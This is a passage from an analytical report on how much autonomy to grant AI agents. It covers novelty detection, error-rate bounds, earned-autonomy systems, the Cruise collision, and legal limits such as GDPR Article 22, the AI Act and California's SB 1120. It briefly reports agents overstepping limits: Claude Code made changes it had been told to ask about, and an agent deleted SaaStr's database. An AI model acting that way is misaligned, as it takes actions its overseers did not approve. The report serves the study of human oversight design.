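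On the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it discovered at its lowest reasoning setting and 46% at its highest. More reasoning made almost no difference on the everyday tasks. An agent might also leave a solution file alone because using it looks like cheating, and the usage rates don't separate these cases from inattention. Still, the result is consistent with *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), which found that many agents overlook unexpected changes in their surroundings. A rule that an agent should escalate whenever it meets something surprising can therefore fail, because the agent may not react to the surprise. Lin and colleagues point out that a model can't detect a silent fault in a tool through introspection.

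### Distance and disagreement

Engineers can try to measure novelty directly. A model converts each input into internal numbers, called features, that represent patterns in the input. A detector can flag any new case whose features lie far from those of the training examples.

Detecting novelty by distance fails when the model computes nearly the same features for old and new cases. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required it to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily, and the distance measure separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Irrelevant features also weaken detection. Keeping only the relevant ones improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the researchers needed examples of the new images to identify them.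 The best features for detecting one kind of novelty also made the detector worse at detecting others.

Another approach is to ask several models and treat disagreement as a sign that the case is unfamiliar. This can miss unfamiliar cases because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. A company that checks its agent's work with another model from the same vendor therefore learns less from their agreement than it might expect.

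Extra training data can make disagreement between versions of a model a worse detector of novel inputs. The versions that fit the data become more alike as the data grows, and Li and colleagues showed that they then also agree more about images unlike anything in the data.

### Operational design domains

Driving automation has a simpler way to deal with novelty. A vehicle's maker specifies in advance the conditions in which it is designed to drive itself, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. These conditions are called the vehicle's *operational design domain*. A robotaxi's domain might be mapped city streets with speed limits up to 35 mph, by day or night, without snow. If it starts snowing, the car has to stop operating, even if it still seems to be driving well.

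A support company could write a similar domain for its agent, covering refunds of up to $100 that individual customers in the United States request in English, for products on a list, through the current version of the payment system. Ordinary software can check each of these conditions before the agent acts. A request from Canada would go to an employee even if the agent reported 99% confidence. An agent can have both a domain, which limits the circumstances in which it may act, and an action envelope, which limits what it may do.

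The domain is the most dependable of the three methods where it applies, because it needs no estimate from the model. But it covers only conditions that somebody thought to list and that the system can measure. "No snow" is easy to check, but "no customers in distress" requires the model's judgement again. A case can also meet every listed condition and still be new. For example, the widow might write in English, live in Ohio and ask for a $40 refund, but also ask for her husband's photos.

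### How much a clean record proves

Inside the domain, the evidence that the agent works is its record. Suppose it has issued n refunds without an error, and let q be its true error rate. If the refunds are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the error rate at which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

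Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n.

After 30 refunds with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 10%. It falls to about 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000. If one error occurs, it takes about 4,740 refunds in total to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

The bound is an upper limit on the error rate, not an estimate of it, and an agent with 300 clean refunds may be flawless. But an agent that gets one refund in 150 wrong would still produce 300 clean ones about 13% of the time, so the record can't rule out an error rate that high.

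The formula counts independent trials. If the 3,000 refunds came from 30 bulk jobs, and each job would have gone entirely right or entirely wrong, the company has 30 trials and a bound of about 10%. Someone also has to check that the refunds counted as successes were correct. Customers seldom complain about a refund that is too large, so 3,000 refunds without a complaint could include many errors.

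### When past cases stop being comparable

This argument depends heavily on new requests being comparable to those in the record. A new kind of user is the easiest change to quantify. Suppose the 3,000 clean refunds all went to individual customers, and the company then opens the service to businesses, which come to make 10% of requests. The record supports an error rate below 0.1% for individuals but contains no evidence about businesses. If the agent gets 5% of business refunds wrong, its overall error rate could be as high as 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, nearly six times the 0.1% limit the company thinks it has established.

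A model update is harder to judge, because what the company knew about the old version may not apply to the new one, even if the new one is better on average. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods of estimating confidence on a small model before and after it was trained further to use a search tool. On one set of factual questions, four of the six became clearly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The worst fell from an AUROC of 0.745 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing. One method hardly changed, and one improved from 0.627 to 0.689.

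Even on questions where both versions of the model had the same search results and gave the same answer, the three methods the researchers examined did worse on the updated model. Substituting the old version's reasoning recovered 11% to 52% of the remaining loss, so these methods had partly learned how the old model reasoned instead of what makes an answer right. The effect varied a lot between models. The method that did worst scored 0.42 on a set of trivia questions after one small model's update and 0.71 after another's.

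One signal predicted correctness about equally well before and after the update, with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. This was the agreement among five final answers that the model wrote from the same reasoning. Ren and colleagues used it to readjust a confidence estimate without marking the new model's answers. The adjusted estimate averaged 0.72, which is useful for sorting cases but well short of what a 99.9% threshold requires.

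Replacing one agent with another can have little effect on how accurately a program predicts success, though there are exceptions. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) trained a program to predict from the early steps of a coding run whether the run would succeed, then applied it to agents left out of its training. Across ten agents and 500 tasks, after a correction for the agents' different success rates, the program's error typically differed between two new agents by only about 2 percentage points for predictions of success and about 4 points for predictions of failure. But it overestimated GPT-5-mini's chances by about 14 points, and this error persisted through every check on those tasks. Cao could not reproduce the pattern on a second benchmark. A company using GPT-5-mini would not have seen the problem in an average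 across agents.

New tools also have uneven effects. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) changed the tools available to the model Qwen3.5-9B on 300 tasks without changing what the correct tool did.

| Change to the tools | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Renamed and reordered the inputs | 0.7 points |
| Altered the descriptions, including outdated examples | 1.3 points |
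| Added one tool with an overlapping description | 4.7 points |
| All of these | 5.0 points |

Adding one tool caused nearly all of the drop in performance, even though the original tool was still available and worked as before. Most of the resulting errors were malformed requests that ordinary software could detect. When the researchers returned those requests to the model with a list of the faults, it solved 19 of the 22 tasks that it had solved before the changes but failed after them. Stronger models may need less of this help. On a different benchmark with heavier changes, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by only 2.5 points.

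Restarting the record after every change would keep it short. If the vendor updates the model every month and the agent issues 1,000 refunds a month, the record never passes 1,000 refunds, and the bound never falls below 0.3%. The company can keep an old version in service for longer, or test the new version on thousands of saved cases whose right answers it already knows. Saved cases cost little to run, but they can't show how the new version handles kinds of requests that only started arriving this month.

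A case should count as new only if it differs from past cases in ways that affect the system's chance of success. If every difference counted, every refund would be new and the record would be worthless, because the customer, the date and the wording always differ. A customer's first name shouldn't affect whether a refund is correct, but the currency might.

The problem with this reply is that people are poor at guessing which differences matter to a language model. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that an extra, optional tool caused more trouble than renamed inputs. A programmer would probably expect the opposite, because renamed inputs break ordinary software outright. So even when there is a plausible reason to ignore a difference, it is worth varying that one thing and running the cases again. When there is no time for such a test, the stakes should decide whether the situation is presumed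 familiar or new. A new phrasing in a request to change a newsletter setting can count as familiar until something goes wrong, but a new currency in a $5,000 refund should count as new until somebody has tested it.

### Earned autonomy

Many deployers give a system more freedom as its record grows. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a coding agent that does this automatically. They first surveyed 21 software engineers. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

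Hedwig treats a developer's decisions as training data. It scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the program it could affect, how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions, and the model's stated confidence. In the published demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 go ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 go ahead with a note in the summary, and those below 0.20 wait for the developer. After each decision, Hedwig adjusts the weight of every feature. Five approvals on a minor file make it less likely to ask about that file in later sessions, and three denials on a file that other programs depend on make it more likely to ask. Fixed prohibitions, such as never writing to the folder that holds live settings, override the score. A developer can also withdraw trust from one area of the program without resetting the rest.

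Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 11 changes to a small program. They simulated a cautious developer and a permissive one, giving Hedwig a history of their decisions and Claude Code a written description of their preferences. An AI judge ruled that the cautious developer would want to review four of the changes. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code asked about two of the four and made the other two without asking, although it had been instructed to ask. This count excludes its standard permission prompts. For the permissive developer, the judge ruled that no questions were needed. Hedwig asked four, and Claude Code asked none. This was a single run with no real users, so it illustrates how Hedwig works but doesn't show that developers would be better off using it.

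Five approvals are weak evidence of reliability. Even if all five edits were correct, they would rule out only error rates above 45%. Five approvals without comment might well be enough to show that a developer probably doesn't want to be asked about a sixth edit to the same file, but that doesn't show that the edits work. In the survey, 13 of the 21 engineers named subtle bugs that slip past review as a leading concern, and Hedwig's history records each edit containing such a bug as an approval. Hedwig runs the project's own tests, which catch some of these bugs. Users also tend to rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience, so a late approval may involve less checking than an early one.

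Approvals also changed how much Hedwig relied on the model's stated confidence. In a simulation with 15 decisions per developer, the weight on confidence rose by 0.27 for the cautious developer and 0.81 for the permissive one. An agent whose developer approves nearly everything therefore comes to rely more on its own confidence, which is bad if the model is as overconfident as the coding agents Kaddour and colleagues tested.

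Past approvals can justify a new action if the reasons for them still apply and someone has checked how the approved actions turned out. For example, a developer who approved a deletion in a test database may have approved it only because the data was fake. Permission to read a file also does not justify letting the agent change it, and in the demonstration Hedwig asked before writing to files it could already read freely.

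An action with higher stakes also requires a longer record. If 300 correct refunds of about $200 are just enough to let the support agent issue the next one alone, a $2,000 refund requires about 3,000, even if it is equally easy to get right.

### The Cruise collision

When an AI system meets something new, designers usually want it to fall back on a safe default, such as stopping. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (NHTSA, 2023), which Cruise submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, the car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over instead of staying still. Fortune (2024) reported that it dragged her 20 feet and severely injured her.

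Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise had also faced public criticism for cars that stopped and blocked streets. The goal is a stable stop, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, nothing guarantees that the risk is minimal.

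Koopman reconstructed the timing from the investigators' reports. The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after it hit the pedestrian and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. It stopped for good at 8.8 seconds, and only because a wheel slipping against the pedestrian's body had triggered a fault response. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

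A rule to ask for help when unsure would probably not have prevented this, because the software had already settled on the wrong description of the crash. The fleet's long record of safe driving was also little use as evidence, because nearly all of it involved no collision and so did not test what a car does after one. Cruise needed about three weeks of searching its driving data and running simulations to work out when the fault could recur, partly because the circumstances were rare.

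How rare the events were depends on how broadly they are described. Cruise employees called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to keep track of a pedestrian through such an impact, and that exact chain of events may never happen again. But the car had also lost track of a person a few feet away and then hit something, which is a much broader class of situation. Designers could have planned for that without foreseeing the other driver. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone under the car, and that a brief wait for remote staff is worth the delay to traffic. The staff connected within five seconds, so the wait could have been short.

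Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed its collision detection so that the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October. But staying still is not always safe, for example on a railway crossing. Similarly, an AI agent that halts halfway through moving customer records may leave some of them in neither system, and one that rolls back its changes may erase a colleague's work. Before halting or rolling back, the agent or the software around it needs to check which changes have already taken effect and who has built on them since.

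## Legal and regulatory requirements: limits that are not weighed

A deployer can usually justify giving an agent more autonomy by reducing the harm its errors can do, for example with a tested backup, or by gathering more evidence that it is reliable, such as a longer record of correct refunds. Legal requirements apply regardless of such improvements. In California, for example, state law forbids a health insurer's agent to deny a treatment as medically unnecessary, even if the agent's judgments of medical necessity are right 99.99% of the time.

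A legal ban on acting alone is stricter than the fixed limits a company can set for itself in the threshold formula, because it applies even to an agent that is certain to be right. The deployer has to pick the cheapest remaining option. The formula also leaves open who should answer the agent's question, but a legal rule often specifies this. For example, if acting alone costs the insurer $2 a case on average, asking a clerk costs $5 and asking a doctor costs $40, an insurer that is legally required to ask a doctor pays $40.

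Adding the expected fine to the cost of acting understates the legal risk. A manager who did this would count a 1% chance of a €1 million fine as €10,000, but European data protection regulators can also order a company to stop processing the data. They also consider whether a breach was intentional when they set the fine, and a written calculation of this kind would be good evidence that it was.

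Law can also rule out asking a person for approval. EU payment rules require banks to complete an instant transfer in euros within ten seconds, so employees don't have time to review each transfer.

The rules that limit autonomy take four forms:

- A *bar on decisions made solely by machine* requires a person to take a real part in certain decisions.
- A *duty to make oversight possible* requires a system's makers to let people watch, override and stop it, but nobody has to approve each action.
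- A *duty that a named professional decide* reserves a decision for someone with a particular licence.
- *Non-binding guidance* recommends approval for some actions and leaves the choice to the deployer.

### Decisions a machine may not make alone

The best-known restriction on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

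A $20 refund is too minor for Article 22 to apply. If the support agent worked for a phone company and cut off a customer in Berlin for suspected fraud, the effect would probably be significant enough, since the customer could miss calls from employers and doctors.

The article has three exceptions, none of which depends on how accurate the system is. A system may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This human review happens after the decision and only on request, so the system may act alone as long as somebody is available to hear the appeal.

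In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. In the case, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

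The Court of Justice was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to the applicant, and the lender could not explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so a company can't wait for a customer to object before complying.

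The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would let a company use the contract exception even when a human could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the change.

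The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Four days later, the European Parliament still had none, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The final negotiations can't begin until Parliament has a position, so the original wording of Article 22 still applies in December 2026.

### Systems that people must be able to oversee

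Article 14 of the EU's AI Act governs the design of "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. In the table, it applies to software that ranks job applicants.

| Clause | Requirement | In the hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Recruiters can see each ranking and the reasons for it |
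| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | Discrimination against older applicants counts, but a slow hiring process doesn't |
| 14(3) | Oversight matches the system's risks, autonomy and context, through features the provider builds in or measures it specifies for the deployer | Software that rejects people automatically needs closer oversight than software that sorts a list |
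| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, and spot malfunctions | Recruiters learn that it handles career breaks badly |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine | Training includes rankings that turned out to be wrong |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Recruiters know that a score of 80 isn't an 80% chance of success |
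| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or override its output | A recruiter can interview someone it ranked last |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stopping it doesn't leave rejection emails half sent |
| 14(5) | For systems that identify people remotely by face or other biometric data, two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control | Not relevant |

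The first four paragraphs of Article 14 do not require a person to approve each ranking. They would allow the company to let the software run under supervision, or even reject applicants without prior approval, though Article 22 of the GDPR would probably forbid those rejections. Oversight must always be possible, but Article 14(3) makes the amount depend on risk and context, which the deployer still has to weigh. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

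These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as the hiring software, but a separate omnibus law on AI postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by existing EU product-safety laws, such as those built into regulated products
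- 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for systems intended for public authorities

The law firm says the postponement was partly caused by delays to the technical standards that companies need to show compliance. The duties do not apply to a stand-alone system already on the market before December 2027 until someone substantially modifies it. A company that launches its hiring software in November 2027 may therefore never have to meet Article 14 if it leaves the software unchanged. If it makes an unplanned change that affects compliance, such as switching to a very different model, the duties could apply in full.

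Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has a similar form. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every strike, though people often read it that way. It allows autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Most of them need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before the military uses them. Some supervised defences, such as those that protect ships against missiles, are exempt.

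The human judgment can therefore come well before the shot, when a commander chooses the weapon, the area and the time. The directive does not define "appropriate" numerically. This lets the military treat a missile defence differently from a drone that hunts vehicles, but it makes a breach hard to prove.

The directive binds only the department, and the executive can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary asking how the department would reduce the risks if a revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. Any new version would replace the 2023 wording described here.

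The wording matters more if AI vendors can't set their own limits. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a policy under which vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon had taken action against Anthropic after the company rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against fully autonomous weapons. Without safeguards in the contract, only law and departmental policy limit what the military may do with a model.

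### Decisions reserved for a professional

Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has applied to health insurers and the companies they hire to review requests for treatment. Both may use AI in the review, but the AI may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, may determine whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

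The law also requires the software to base its output on the patient's own clinical information, not solely on data about groups. For example, it can't recommend a three-day stay for everyone just because most patients go home three days after an operation. Regulators can inspect the software, and the insurer must review its performance periodically.

SB 1120 is narrower than Article 22 because it covers only one kind of decision, but it is stricter because it has no exception for consent or contract. It also limits who may approve a refusal. A claims clerk's approval wouldn't make a refusal lawful, even though an experienced clerk might catch as many errors as a doctor.

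The law is less clear about approvals. Its ban on denying, delaying or modifying care does not cover them, so under that ban alone an agent could approve a scan in seconds. But if an approval counts as a determination that the scan is necessary, the rule on licensed professionals also applies. Reading that rule to exclude approvals fits the law's purpose better, because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, whereas a mistaken refusal can harm the patient's health.

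### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore has no binding rule of this kind for AI agents in general, but its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes a voluntary guide, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The first version came out in January, and the May update incorporated feedback from more than 60 companies. The guide explains how to choose an autonomy level in more detail than the other documents discussed here.

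IMDA splits risk into impact and likelihood and lists factors for each. The examples in the table are its own, slightly shortened.

| Factor | What it affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error in the work | Impact | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Public information only | Customers' personal data |
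| Scope of actions | Impact | Reads a database with a few set tools | Changes the database, or operates any program on a computer |
| Reversibility | Impact | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the company |
| Access to external systems | Both | Internal tools and trusted documents | Outside services and the open web |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step |
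| Task complexity | Likelihood | Extracting action points from a transcript | Applying a subtle data-sharing policy |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | Built in-house | A vendor that reveals little about its agent |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working in sequence | Several agents that hand work to each other |

IMDA's framework includes stakes and reversibility but not model confidence. It mentions a confidence score only as something that might help the person who reviews a request. It also treats autonomy as a cause of risk, although the deployer is assessing risk partly to choose the autonomy level. The deployer therefore has to repeat the assessment for each level it is considering. The framework gives the factors no weights, so two companies could use it on the same agent and reach different answers.

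IMDA suggests requiring human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- *High-stakes actions*, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law.
- *Irreversible actions*, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- *Unusual behaviour*, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. This checkpoint picks up some novel situations.
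- *Limits that users set for themselves*, such as approving any purchase above a certain amount.

The second item, like the R4 class, would cover every email a support agent sends, so a sensible deployer would read it together with the first.

Under the framework, an approval request should also be short and make the risk clear. The reviewer may need to edit a complex plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it, and the company can require a written reason for a high-risk action. If the reviewer is unreachable, or the company has no approval policy for a new type of action, IMDA suggests denying the action by default. This is a good default for deletions but a poor one for urgent actions, such as disconnecting a computer that is leaking data.

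Like Safin and Balta, IMDA prefers limits in software to those in written instructions. Its companion study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, also applies this preference to approval requirements.

The case studies show how companies have drawn the line in practice.

| Company | What the agent does without prior staff approval | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Dayos, business software | Resolves 60% of internal IT tickets, such as password resets | An engineer approves fixes for another 30%, and the agent doesn't touch the last 10% |
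| OCBC, bank | Extracts figures from clients' documents and drafts a memo on the source of their wealth | Staff validate the memo and make all credit, onboarding and risk decisions |
| X0PA, recruitment software | Scores and ranks candidates | Recruiters control shortlisting and final selection |
| Tencent, coding assistant | Reads files | The user approves file edits for one session and shell commands for a whole project |
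| Terminal 3, data privacy | Runs the monthly payroll within set limits | The human resources director authorises those limits before each cycle |

Dayos comes closest to the approach in this report. It scored each type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Password resets, access requests and status questions went into the lowest tier. For these, the agent proposes a solution, the person who raised the ticket confirms it or objects, and an employee audits a sample every two weeks. An engineer must approve changes to accounting codes and work on failed software connections. The agent is not allowed to handle security changes or releases of live software.

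The lowest tier seems to allow too much. Dayos calls every action in it reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor can read the account before anyone resets the password again. The impostor would also be the one confirming the solution, and the next audit could be two weeks away. Access requests also seem similar to the permission changes that Dayos puts in its highest tier.

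Under Terminal 3's action envelope, the director signs a digital authorisation each month that sets which employee records the agent may use, the expense limits and a cap on the total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The cap would stop the agent from paying everyone twice, but it wouldn't by itself catch the agent swapping two salaries.

The drug company MSD bases its internal approval process for AI agents on five levels of agency. Agents at the lowest levels get a light review, and those at the highest can't run until the company has software in place that enforces policy while they operate. MSD also confines vendors' agents to the vendors' own products by default, because nobody has exhaustively tested them across several systems. At Stability Solutions, which builds data-verification software, employees check messages from outsiders before they reach the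 company's public-facing agent.

None of these accounts gives an error rate, so they show what companies do but not how well it works. They also show how guidance differs from law. Dayos intends to reconsider its ban on security changes as safeguards improve, but a Californian insurer with an equally good new safeguard would have to wait for the legislature to change the law.

### The clerk who always agrees

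Suppose the phone company's AI agent recommends which accounts to cut off, and a clerk approves every recommendation. A person has formally made each decision, but the outcomes would be the same without the clerk.

Under guidance that European regulators adopted in 2018, a company can't escape Article 22 through token human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber pointed to employees who had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated.

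A licensed doctor's signature alone wouldn't satisfy SB 1120 either. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and described the process as a way to speed up payment for routine claims. The law requires doctors to consider the patient's history, which they could hardly do in 1.2 seconds.

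IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, since a low rate may mean that reviewers are approving actions without checking them. But from the outside, this is hard to distinguish from an agent that is rarely wrong. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, even a perfect reviewer would find nothing to reject in about 37% of batches of 100 cases. A regulator would learn more from the reviewers' working conditions. A clerk who has 20 seconds per case, can't see the customer's history and needs a manager's permission to disagree isn't making the decision, whatever the rejection rate. Even under better conditions, reviewers might not catch errors, and a legal duty to include them doesn't ensure that they will.

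### Rankings and workflows

A system can determine an outcome even when a person formally makes the decision. Suppose an agent ranks 500 job applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20. However carefully the recruiter considers those 20, the ranking alone determines the outcome for the other 480. The SCHUFA ruling supports this view, because a recruiter who rejects applicants unread draws on the ranking as strongly as possible. A checkpoint at shortlisting, like X0PA's, helps only if the recruiter can see and consider the candidates below the cutoff.

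The AI Act exempts some high-risk uses in which the AI performs a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people, as systems that rank applicants normally do. SB 1120 also covers some rankings, because an insurer's software delays care if it moves a request to the back of the queue after rating the treatment unnecessary, even though a doctor will eventually decide.

Workflows are harder because an agent can reach a significant result through steps that each look harmless. Suppose the phone company's agent lowers a customer's trust rating, turns off card payments for customers with low ratings, sends a reminder about the unpaid bill and then lets the contract lapse. The customer loses their phone service without any person having decided that they should. A permission check that evaluates each action separately would miss this, because the individual actions are only a changed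 number, a changed setting, an email and an expired contract.

The Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in the SCHUFA case and accepted that it can cover a number of acts that affect a person. This suggests that the whole sequence could count as a decision, but the case concerned a single score, so applying the ruling to an agent's workflow is an extrapolation. The company's safest course is to list the outcomes that would legally count as decisions, such as losing service, and require a person to approve the step that causes each one.

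The military has the same problem. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should be updated to cover a whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. One program might identify vehicles, another rank them and a third assign drones to them, and none would be a weapon by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours smaller changes that tighten the existing definitions. However much is rewritten, a definition that covers only the final launcher would miss most of the choices that lead to a strike.

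### Whether legal categories track risk

Legal categories can require review where it adds little. Suppose 0.1% of the care refusals by the Californian insurer's agent are wrong, and each wrong refusal causes $2,000 of harm. Having doctors review 10,000 refusals at $40 each would cost $400,000 and prevent at most $20,000 of harm. The threshold formula would let the agent act alone at 98% confidence.

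Legal requirements can also omit review where it would help a great deal. If a deletion by an agent has a 1% chance of ruining a database worth $500,000, the expected loss is $5,000, so a $40 review is clearly worthwhile. None of the binding rules described here would require anyone to approve the deletion. Article 22 concerns decisions about people, and Article 14 covers only listed high-risk uses and certain products. Neither would have covered the agent that deleted SaaStr's database on Replit.

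The strongest objection to the insurer's calculation is that the insurer supplied the numbers. It estimated its own error rate and chose the dollar value of harm to a patient, and it saves money whenever it refuses care, rightly or wrongly. If a rule ignores the calculation, the insurer can't get around it by changing the numbers. SB 1120 is also better targeted than it first appears, because it requires a doctor to decide any refusal of care, which is where the company's interests conflict most with the patient's.

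Fixed categories have practical advantages too. A patient can find out whether a doctor signed the refusal, and a regulator can check the doctor's licence, but neither could easily audit an estimate of p. A company can design its product around a known rule before launch. People may also reasonably want a person to hear their side before they lose a job or a loan, even if that person makes no fewer mistakes than the machine.

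Legal limits can be less predictable than they seem, because lawyers can argue for years about what counts as a "similarly significant" effect or "appropriate" human judgment, or about how strongly a lender draws on a score. SB 1120 is clearer because it names the decision and the profession, but legislators have to write a new rule for every field to be that specific.

Legal categories seem to depend more on who could be hurt and whether they can defend themselves than on how likely or serious an error is. That is a good reason to obey them even when a risk calculation would allow more autonomy, but it doesn't mean that everything outside them is safe. The date a requirement takes effect can also have little to do with risk. An EU company can run hiring software today without meeting Article 14 because legislators postponed the duty by sixteen months, though the danger to applicants did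 not fall.

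## What human approval adds

Every argument so far for giving an agent less autonomy relies on a person catching errors the agent would otherwise make. The value of approval depends on how many errors reviewers catch, and recent experiments suggest they can catch very few.

### When the reviewer misses errors

The threshold formula can take account of missed errors. Let r be the fraction of the agent's errors that the reviewer catches, and assume for now that the reviewer never blocks a correct action. Acting alone still costs (1 − p) × W on average. Asking costs A plus the harm from the errors the reviewer misses, which is (1 − p) × (1 − r) × W. Acting is therefore cheaper when

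(1 − p) × r × W < A,

and the threshold becomes

τ = 1 − A/(r × W).

A perfect reviewer has r = 1, which gives the original formula. The values of r in the table are made up for illustration.

| Errors the reviewer catches (r) | Threshold if W = 4 × A | If W = 100 × A | If W = 1,000 × A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 25% | 0% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 10% | Never ask | 90% | 99.0% |

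If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking a reviewer for approval, and the reviewer catches less than a quarter of the errors, asking is never worthwhile, even for an agent that is always wrong.

The threshold falls as reviewers get worse, which favors more autonomy, but improving the review may save more. The formula compares acting alone only with the review the company has now. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time, a wrong action costs $8, and a $2 review catches half the errors. Acting alone costs $3.20 per action on average and asking costs $3.60, so the company would save 40 cents by dropping the review. If spending another 50 cents on each review raised the catch rate to 90%, the cost of asking would fall to $2.82, a saving of 78 cents.

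At high stakes, the threshold hardly changes, which can hide how little a poor reviewer contributes. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, each wrong action costs $2,000, and a review costs $2. A reviewer who catches 20% of the errors lowers the average cost per action, including the review, from $20 to $18, so the review is worthwhile. A perfect reviewer would lower it to $2.

### Automation bias and complacency

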